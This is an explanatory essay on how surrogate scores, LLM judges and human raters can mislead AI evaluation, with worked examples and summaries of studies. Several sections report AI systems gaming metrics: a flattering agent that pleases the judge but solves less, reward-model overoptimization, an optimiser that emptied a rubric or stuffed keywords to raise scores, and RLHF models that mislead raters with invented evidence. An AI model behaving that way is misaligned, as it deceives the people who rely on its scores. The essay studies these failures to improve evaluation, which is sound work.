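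Margueritte and colleagues also show why one past success is poor evidence for a surrogate. Under mild assumptions, almost any single variable that the treatment affects can match its average effect on the outcome, after suitable rescaling. Suppose a new prompt once raised satisfaction by 6 points and made replies 30 words longer. A metric that awards 0.2 points per word would reproduce that gain exactly, though nobody should use it to choose the next prompt. (Evidence from many product changes is more useful, and live experiments can supply it.)

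Statisticians have found conditions that exclude the paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews this work, including testable conditions that are sufficient and almost necessary to exclude it for average effects. Other researchers have bounded how many individuals a treatment might harm while improving their surrogate. An evaluator with only judge scores can't apply these results, which also require data or assumptions about how the scores relate to the outcome.

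### The flattering agent and the transport of a calibration

Suppose the broadband company's judge approves or rejects each reply, and the company uses customer satisfaction as its oracle. The company replaces its agent with one that flatters customers, and the judge tends to approve flattering replies. Customers find the flattery pleasant enough, but the new agent solves fewer of their problems.

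| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that the judge approves | 50% | 80% |
| Customers satisfied with an approved reply | 80% | 60% |
| Customers satisfied with a rejected reply | 40% | 30% |
| Customers satisfied overall | 60% | 54% |
| Correlation between approval and satisfaction | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Approval rises by 30 points while satisfaction falls by 6. The correlation is positive for each agent, and it stays positive (about 0.29) if the company pools equal numbers of replies from both. A team that checked only this correlation would find no reason to distrust the judge.

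Calibration doesn't help here, because the company calibrated on the old agent's data. In that data, approved replies satisfied 80% of customers and rejected ones 40%. Applying these rates to the new agent gives a prediction of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, which is 18 points too high. The company expects satisfaction to rise by 12 points, but it falls by 6.

This is a failure of transport, which requires the errors of the calibration rule f to average zero over the new system's replies:

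E[Y − f(S)] = 0 under the new system

For the flattering agent, this average is 54% − 72% = −18 points. Approved replies make up 80% of the total and are each 20 points less likely to satisfy than before, so they contribute −16 points. Rejected replies contribute the other −2.

Transport is a weaker requirement than Prentice's criterion, as Landesberg and Narayan point out. Suppose customers were satisfied with 75% of the new agent's approved replies and 60% of its rejected ones. The prediction of 72% would be exactly right, because the rule would overrate the approved replies and underrate the rejected ones by amounts that cancel. The company could report this average with confidence, but it would be wrong to use the rule on individual replies, because it puts an approved reply 40 points ahead of a rejected one when the true difference would be 15.

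Landesberg and Narayan learned a calibration on one language model and applied it to four other systems. It transported well to a near-copy of the original, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a system that they had deliberately made unhelpful, overstating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are encouraging for ordinary upgrades, but they cover only a few systems and use another language model as the oracle. A deliberately unhelpful system is also easier to spot than a flattering one.

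The same rule can fail when the agent stays the same but its customers change. During a regional outage, for example, a polite reply that usually satisfies customers may satisfy almost none of them, so the company needs new oracle labels, just as it does for a new agent.

### When the judge is more accurate for one system

A judge can also favour one system just by making more mistakes on it. Suppose agent A solves a customer's problem 60% of the time and agent B 55%. The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of successes that it marks as successes, is 0.9 for both agents. Its *specificity*, the share of failures that it marks as failures, is 0.9 for A but only 0.7 for B, perhaps because B writes confidently even when it is wrong.

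The judged success rate includes the successes that the judge recognises and the failures that it mistakes for successes:

- Agent A: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 58%
- Agent B: 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 63%

A is actually 5 points better than B, but the judge scores B 5 points higher. The judge assesses 90% of A's replies correctly and 81% of B's, so a check on equal numbers of replies from each would put its accuracy at about 86%, which many teams would accept without further questions.

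If the judge had been equally accurate for both agents, with a specificity of 0.9, B would have scored 54% and A would still have led, by 4 points instead of the true 5. In general, when the error rates are the same for both agents, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This factor is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so the order is preserved. In this example, the order reverses once the specificity for B falls below about 0.81.

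The company can recover the true rate from the judged rate if it knows how accurate the judge is:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the correct judge accuracy figures for each model, this gives 60% for A and 55% for B. But suppose the company measured the judge's accuracy only on A and used the same figures for both. It would then calculate B's success rate as (0.63 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 66%, so the correction would increase B's false lead from 5 points to about 6.

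Among replies that left customers dissatisfied, the judge rejected 75% of the old agent's but only 30% of the new, flattering agent's. So a company that reports a judge's accuracy should report it separately for each system it compares.

### Choosing the reply with the highest score

So far the company has used the judge only to measure agents. Many developers also use a judge to choose replies. In this method, called *best-of-n*, they generate several replies to each message and send the one that scores highest. Choosing replies by a surrogate score introduces a separate error, even if the judge is unbiased.

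Suppose the judge's score is S = Q + U, where Q is the reply's true quality and U is an error unrelated to quality. Both are normally distributed with the same variance, so the score's correlation with quality is 0.71. The highest score out of 100 replies will be above average by about 3.5 times the standard deviation of quality. On average, half of that gap comes from the reply's quality and half from error, because the two have equal variance.

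| Replies to choose from | Average score of the winner | Its true quality | Quality of the best reply available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Choosing the reply that the judge scores highest still helps, because the winner's true quality rises with the number of replies. But the judge also overrates the winner by more. Although the judge's errors average zero over all replies, selection favours the replies it overrates. The same bias arises when a company tests 100 prompts and reports the highest average score. Scoring more replies per prompt reduces the error from small samples, but the company needs the oracle to find the error from the judge's consistent biases.

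Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For a normally distributed quality and an independent normal error, the expected quality of a reply that scores s is:

E[Q | S = s] = E[Q] + (s − E[Q] − E[U]) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(U))

The final fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. It is one half when quality and error have equal variances. If the error had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the winner's apparent advantage would be real.

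In this model, the judge captures a share of the possible gain equal to its correlation with quality. For example, a judge with a correlation of about 0.71 captures 1.8 of a possible 2.5. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge with a correlation of 0.47 on 5,000 prompts with four replies each. It captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice, while the model would predict about 47%. It picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

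Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good replies from every model and others get poor ones, so the judge and the reference labels agree about which prompts went well. This agreement doesn't help anyone choose among four replies to one prompt. When Landesberg compared replies only with others to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 scores and gave both replies the same score in about two thirds of comparisons.

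Landesberg found the same pattern with five judges on a smaller sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all replies | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

For all five, the share captured is close to the correlation within prompts, as the simple model predicts. The overall correlation is always higher and is easy to inflate. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each prompt, the main judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good replies apart.

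Recalibrating the scores made almost no difference to selection, because a rule that corrects the average can still leave the replies in the same order. In one test of matched pairs, asking the judge to compare two replies directly raised the share captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, 500 of those pairs were very easy, and the advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four replies per prompt. Landesberg concedes that the reference labels are only proxies for true quality, so all these figures describe how well the judges recover the oracle's choice.

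### Pushing harder on the judge

In the simple model, choosing from more replies always improves quality, but this depends on the errors being independent and well behaved. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a false claim to have fixed the fault, that earns the highest possible score. Its true quality is 2 standard deviations below average. With four replies, the trick almost never appears, and the top-scoring reply's quality averages about 0.7 standard deviations above average. With 100 replies, it averages 1.4 above. With 1,000 replies, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and the top-scoring reply averages 0.4 below, which is worse than picking at random.

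If the company compared the judge with its specialists on 500 random replies, it would probably miss this, because there is a 61% chance that none of those replies would contain a trick. The judge would look equally reliable in that comparison whether the company planned to choose from four replies or from 1,000.

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of decline, which they call *overoptimization*. They studied *reward models*, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Developers use these models to train language models. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, the surrogates, on those labels. They then optimised a language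 model against each surrogate.

The surrogate's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much the distribution of its replies has changed. For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. If d is the square root of KL, the gold score follows this curve:

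R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the surrogate. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. They note that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because expected quality would then always increase with the surrogate's score. Some of the surrogates' errors must therefore have become worse at the extremes, as with the trick reply.

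Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score. For reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to earn higher scores, Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early, and didn't measurably improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance from that point.

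*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends this experiment to methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The results, measured by how often GPT-4 prefers the model's replies, fit the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, so removing the explicit surrogate doesn't remove overoptimization. Correcting for reply length didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse.

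In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They prove that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, the data provide no more information to guide optimisation, and optimising further risks exploiting the surrogate's errors.

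Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and chose from as many as 8,192 replies. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score closely followed the square root of log M. This 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of log M by only about 40%, so more comparisons make a surrogate safer to optimise against, but very slowly.

In both sets of experiments with a gold reward model, the gold standard is also a model. Researchers can therefore score every reply with both the surrogate and the oracle, and measure the gap between them exactly. They can't measure how far the gold model itself departs from the ideal judgement this way, and heavy optimisation against even a perfect copy of the gold model would exploit that difference too.

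### A judge that improved when it lost its instructions

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how a production team used a language model to optimise prompts against automatic scores in work on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. In one project, a judge model rated software repositories from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's ratings and a set of reference ratings.

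In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced unstructured prose with no ratings, and the team's software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty prompt as the best candidate, a mistake that only a human audit caught.

Giving every repository a 3 can produce a lower average error than judging each one, because expert ratings are often close to the middle of the scale. Suppose experts rate four repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge correctly identifies the best repository, but its ratings are too high, with an average error of 1.25. Rating everything 3 has an average error of 0.5 but doesn't distinguish between the repositories. A team that wants to rank repositories should therefore measure whether the judge puts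 them in the right order, as well as how close its ratings are to the experts' ratings.

Senior engineers provided the reference ratings for only 15 of the 54 repositories. A strong model rated the other 39, after the team had tuned it until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Wahi admits that this puts a language model in the position the paper argues against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark. A judge that moves closer to these ratings may partly be learning the tendencies of the model that produced most of them.

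In other failures, the optimiser exploited whatever raised the score most easily. In one compliance task, the judge favoured explanations that contained certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt to require stock phrases containing those keywords in every explanation, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. In another task, a software bug had marked a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked it wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In a one-off evaluation, the wrong label would have lowered the score by one point, but here it made the agent itself worse.

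The team also tried to fix the code-quality judge by rewriting its rubric. Over four rounds, exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above its starting level of 46.3%. It reached 51.9% only when the team made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi concludes that such structural constraints work better than instructions. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since the improvement over the starting level was 3 of 54 repositories in a single run.

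Wahi mainly recommends letting mechanical checks overrule the judge. The team would reject any prompt that breaks the required output format, however highly the judge rates it. This would have stopped the empty rubric but not the keyword trick, because the explanations in that case were in the correct format and the judge rated them highly.

The team also kept some cases hidden from the optimiser. On its largest set of contract tasks, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 optimisation cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi treats this as evidence that the improvement is general, though 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. More importantly, the same kind of judge scored both sets. Hidden cases can show that an agent hasn't memorised the visible ones, but an agent that has learned to produce what the judge scores highly will do well on them too. To find out whether the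 contracts had improved, the team would need contract reviewers to compare the edits from before and after optimisation without knowing which were which.

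## How good are human raters as the reference?

If the team asked contract reviewers to compare the edits, the reviewers would become the oracle, and their mistakes would limit what the comparison could show. Evaluators often overlook this. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which outputs people should label, and it defines the human score as the ground truth. Expert raters can be expensive (the paper cites up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist), so many evaluators use cheaper people.

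Crowd workers are strangers paid to label outputs. They follow instructions but usually have no special knowledge of the subject. Users judge replies to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, but they often can't tell whether the facts are right. Experts can check the facts, but they cost the most and don't know the user.

People in each group disagree with one another, partly because of noise and partly because they hold different legitimate views. They also share some mistakes, which measuring their agreement can't detect.

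### Crowd workers and confident answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what crowd workers reward and what they miss. The models are now old, but the design is still useful. In the first part, one group of workers gave 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. False statements, and statements that misreported the material in the request, lowered it much less, so a text could contain them and still score well.

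The workers also agreed less about factual errors, which take more effort to check, than about refusals (0.64 versus 0.94, on a scale like kappa's where 1 is perfect agreement).

In the second part, Hosking and colleagues looked for a shared bias. They instructed the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. The workers saw the 1,500 answers but not the instructions. Since an instruction might change how many errors a model really made, the three researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

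Crowd workers missed many of the factual errors and misreported details in the answers, especially in assertive ones. They found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, but the workers' estimates barely changed.

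The researchers used their own labels as the reference, and they concede that these are not strictly unbiased. Still, the kind of bias they found can reverse a ranking. If the broadband company compares a confident agent with a cautious one, crowd workers will overlook more of the confident agent's mistakes.

### Training a model on human approval

A model can also learn what raters overlook. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a language model to score well on a reward model that predicts human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes the model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

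The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. They trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a general reward model trained on users' votes. Then 35 people with experience of reading tasks and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes for each output and programmers had ten.

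| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often raters approved an output | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the outputs were hardly more correct. In the task-specific reading condition, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than random guessing. Between 71% and 90% of the raters became less accurate, depending on the condition, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Lower effort doesn't explain it either, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained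 reading model had learned to support wrong answers with convincing invented evidence and consistent arguments, while the original model often contradicted itself.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the training was unrealistic. The software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from them. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and complete passages. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, it learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

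This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it matters less for how good raters are. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and whatever produced those arguments, paid and experienced readers approved most of the wrong answers that came with them. An evaluator who relies on timed raters should expect the same problem with any system that has learned to be persuasive, though these experiments can't show how common such systems are.

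### Users

The user votes behind the general reward came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two models and choose the better one. Wen and colleagues point out that these voters are untrained and anonymous, and may spend only a minute on a comparison.

Users often disagree because they want different things, so their disagreement is weaker evidence of error than disagreement among people checking the same fact. But they share a bias towards replies that are pleasant to read. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues put this down to the answers' wordy, chatty style. Wen and colleagues cite another 2023 experiment, in which a model trained on upvotes from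 Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, began to write longer and worse answers. Even Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

A user's vote is good evidence of whether a reply was clear and answered her question, but poor evidence of whether it was true, unless she already knew the answer or could easily test it. For example, a broadband customer can test advice to restart the router but can't easily test an explanation of why the line failed.

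### How often experts agree

Experts should do better on facts, but they disagree more than many evaluators expect. The largest recent body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which physicians decide whether a model's reply meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and almost every case had only two physicians.

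Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two physicians who ignored the replies and answered at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The actual disagreement rate is lower, but not by much.

Dismissing the harshest graders would do little to reduce this disagreement. Differences in physicians' overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Differences between criteria explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and nothing Borgohain and Mariathas tested accounted for much of it.

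Physicians had separately tagged some of the HealthBench questions by type of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% when a question was ambiguous or left out information that someone could have supplied, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. It was only 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because physicians find it easy to agree that a good reply should admit such uncertainty. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may be inconsistency within each physician, but how much is unknown because no physician judged the same case twice. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

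Agreement is similar outside medicine. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to compare deliverables such as spreadsheets and slide decks without telling them who had made each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead.

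These figures measure disagreement between experts, so they don't rule out a bias that the experts share. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that experts may have recognised some models by their style, such as frequent dashes. If most experts were prejudiced against AI work, they would agree more often, but the scores would be less accurate.

Experts can also share a bad criterion. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, compares the criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. Of 985 criteria about medicine, the guidelines supported 881, didn't cover 67 and contradicted 28. For the other nine, evidence or consensus was lacking, according to the guidelines. Two physicians who correctly apply a contradicted criterion will agree, and both will mark down a reply that follows the guideline. The count of 28 is uncertain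 because it is only 2.8% of the total, and the language model that made the comparison had an estimated error rate of up to 3%. Some contradicted criteria may also be right, because a guideline can be out of date.

### The ceiling that label errors set

Even occasional label errors limit how high a system can score. Suppose each output is either right or wrong and a system is right with probability a. Human labels are wrong at rate e, independently of the system's mistakes. The label credits the system in two cases: when the system and the label are both right, and when both are wrong. So the system's measured accuracy is

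a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 90% and a system that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. As with a judge that is equally accurate for both systems, the order stays correct but every difference shrinks to 1 − 2e of its true size, where e is the share of wrong labels.

| True accuracy | Measured, 5% of labels wrong | Measured, 10% wrong | Measured, 20% wrong |
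|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |

Smaller differences take more data to detect. To distinguish a system that is 80% accurate from one that is 85% accurate with the same confidence, an evaluator needs about twice as many outputs when 10% of the labels are wrong as when none are.

She can estimate e from disagreement if she assumes that raters err independently. Two raters then disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at rate d = 2e(1 − e). Solving for e gives

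e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

For the 22.5% disagreement in HealthBench, this gives an error rate of about 13% for each physician, so a perfect system graded by one physician would score only about 87%. The error estimate is too high if some of the disagreements were legitimate, and too low if the physicians shared mistakes.

Shared mistakes also make a panel's majority vote less reliable. For example, suppose two panels each have three raters, and each rater is wrong 10% of the time. The raters on the first panel make errors independently, while those on the second all make the same mistake on 6% of outputs and otherwise make errors independently.

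| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| How often two raters agree | 82% | 92% |
| Error rate of the majority vote | 2.8% | 6.5% |

An evaluator who chose between these panels by their agreement would pick the worse one.

A system can score above the ceiling of 1 − e if it shares the labels' errors. If the raters are right 90% of the time, a system that makes exactly their mistakes will score 100%, while a perfect system will score 90%. An accuracy above 1 − e is therefore a warning that either the labels are better than the evaluator thought or the system has learned their mistakes. The same can happen with errors in published answer keys, or when one model grades another that shares its faults.

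### Can a judge agree with people better than they agree with each other?

Researchers often defend a language-model judge by showing that it agrees with human raters about as well as the raters agree with one another. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, show how easily that comparison goes wrong. They reanalysed three benchmarks from software engineering in which several people had rated every item:

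- 1,163 short summaries of code, each with three ratings for whether the content was adequate, concise and fluent.
- 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change in code. Six people rated how well each message described *what* had changed and *why*.
- 124 snippets of code, which nine students rated for readability.

He and colleagues sorted the items by how much the raters agreed. For summaries and commit messages, high consensus means that all raters gave the same score. Nine students rated readability and were unlikely to all agree often, so high consensus there means that most of them gave the middle score.

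| | High consensus | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, depending on criterion and language | 30–64% | 33–60% | 3–12% |
| Commit messages, *what* | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% |
| Commit messages, *why* | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Readability | 48% | 45% | 7% |

A single agreement figure hides how much agreement varies between items. He et al. use Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa. For the *why* of commit messages, alpha was a respectable-looking 0.69 overall but only 0.40 on the half of the messages with low consensus.

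Earlier studies of these benchmarks pooled the human ratings of each item into one label, usually the median, and measured how well the judge agreed with it. They then compared this with the agreement between individual humans. The comparison favours the judge because pooling removes much of the noise from the label it is compared with, while each human is compared with another individual's noisy ratings.

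In a simple model, each score is true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. Two humans' scores then have a correlation of 0.50. A judge exactly as error-prone as one human has a correlation of 0.65 with the average of six humans, so it appears more accurate than a human even though it is equally accurate.

He and colleagues correct this with a *held-out human*. They remove one rater from the panel, compare that rater's scores with the median of the others, and repeat this for every rater. In the simple model, the held-out human also reaches 0.65, and the judge's advantage disappears. The real data change in the same way. Each row below uses the judge that the original study reported as best.

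| | Humans with one another | Held-out human with the rest | Judge with the pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Java code, content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Summaries of Python code, content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages, *what* | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, *why* | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge's result is better than the one in the first column and worse than the one in the second. The held-out human did better in all nine overall comparisons, although the difference for readability was too uncertain to count.

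### Why disputed items flatter the judge

The LLM judges still seemed to do better than people on the most disputed items. On code summaries in both programming languages with low consensus about content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.43 higher than the held-out human's.

The way disputed items are selected could also explain this lead. An item counts as disputed because its raters gave it different scores, so the selection picks out items on which at least one rater was far from the rest. The judge's scores played no part in the selection, so the selection doesn't make its errors unusually large on those items. The judge would therefore look better than the humans on them even if it were no better overall.

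To test this, He and colleagues treated one of the three human ratings for each summary as the judge's and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. On those summaries, the human "judge" led the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two ratings. Selection alone can therefore produce an apparent advantage at least as large as the model's.

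He and colleagues had six raters per commit message, so they could use three to decide which messages were disputed and the other three for the comparison. On disputed messages about *why*, GPT-4 at first seemed to lead by 0.24. The held-out baseline reduced this to 0.06, and separating the raters this way reduced it to 0.03, which is close to zero. GPT-4 still led by 0.07 when compared with individual raters one at a time, but the same raters were also used to select the messages.

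The newer judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, showed no consistent gain over the older ones, and neither did two methods that combine several model ratings. The main exception was readability, where both combined methods agreed with the students at least as well as a held-out student did. But this was easy to achieve because the students agreed so little with one another.

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) is another example of how much measured agreement depends on disputed items. Five people sorted 470 comments from peer reviews by whether they assessed a paper's claims or judged its value. Two panels of language models matched the most common human label on about 97% of the 352 comments where all five people agreed, but on only 70–75% of the other 118. The agreement figures imply that the average human coder did about as well on the disputed comments, matching the most common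 label on about 73% of them, although each coder's own vote counted towards that label. Na and Kim call the human label a comparison reference and explicitly say it is not an error-free gold standard.

### A single score, and what it can't measure

For evaluators who need one number, He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA). For each item, let H be the average distance between two human scores, J the average distance between the judge and a human, and R the average distance between a random score and a human. The random scores follow the overall frequency of human scores but ignore the item. Each item gets the weight w = R − H, or zero if that is negative, and

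HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

A judge's HCA is 0 if it does no better than random scoring, and 1 if it is as close to people as they are to each other. Suppose three people score one item 5, 5, 5 and another 4, 4, 3, and the judge gives both a 4. If each score from 1 to 5 is equally common overall, the unanimous item has a weight of 2, the other has a weight of 0.67, and the judge's HCA is 0.60. An item with scores of 1, 3 and 5 would have no weight, because those people agree less than random scoring would.

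A judge can have an HCA above 1 without being better than people. If one person scores an item 2 and another scores it 4, a judge that scores it 3 is closer to each of them than they are to each other, whatever score the item deserves.

He and colleagues show that the apparent advantages did not establish superior judging, but they measure everything by closeness to other humans. Their study therefore leaves open the main question of how close the judges come to the ideal judgement. The simple model shows how the two measures can differ if we add a bias that all the humans share and that varies as much as true quality does. A held-out human then has a correlation of 0.78 with the average of the other five, but a judge that saw true quality perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.68 with the average of all six, which is below the human baseline.

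So when a judge scores below the held-out human, it may be worse than people, or it may avoid a mistake that they share. On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45 and GPT-5.5's was −0.01. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether GPT-5.5 is a poor judge of conciseness or applies a different standard from the raters. To find out, researchers could give the summaries to programmers and measure how quickly and correctly they change the code.

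### What makes human raters more accurate?

More time should help when raters would otherwise have to guess. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps fifteen minutes to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The timed raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model's training, although they earned twice as much for a correct decision. This suggests that time matters more than motivation, but nobody tested this by giving the same raters different time limits. More time also doesn't remove all disagreement, since the experts in GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison and still disagreed on 29% of them.

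Tools help raters only as far as they use them well. The programmers could run each program and write tests for it, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, compared with 34 in the benchmark's own test suite, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test they wrote. The evaluator should therefore supply thorough tests instead of relying on raters to write them.

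There is somewhat better evidence for giving raters reference material. The HealthBench figures suggest that supplying missing information could reduce disagreement, but they compare different questions, not the same questions with and without the information. Chandna and colleagues came closer to an experiment, but with models instead of people. Their trained model's accuracy stayed near chance with cut passages and reached 72% with full ones. They restored the passage to both the reward model and the model it was training, so the better-informed judge may explain only part of the gain. For the broadband company, this is still the cheapest improvement to try first, because it already has the customer's account history and fault log and can show them to every rater.

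Narrower questions reveal which faults a system has, but raters don't answer them independently. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers to a different request. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Changing the request can't cause either fault, so a bad first impression had affected these ratings. Physicians in HealthBench judged one criterion at a time and still disagreed often. Criteria that called for a value judgement drew more disagreement, but differences in wording explained only about 1% of it. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, worked examples and trained raters, though they didn't test these remedies.

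*Adjudication*, in which raters discuss a disputed label or a senior colleague decides it, has the least evidence behind it of the methods discussed here. It suits disagreements caused by one rater overlooking something. But evaluators usually adjudicate only the items on which raters disagree, so mistakes that all the raters share remain. On the panel with partly shared errors, perfect adjudication of every dispute would still leave 6% of the labels wrong. An evaluator who has a senior reviewer should therefore also send her a random sample of the unanimous labels, without showing her what the others decided.

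## Can a stronger model serve as the oracle?

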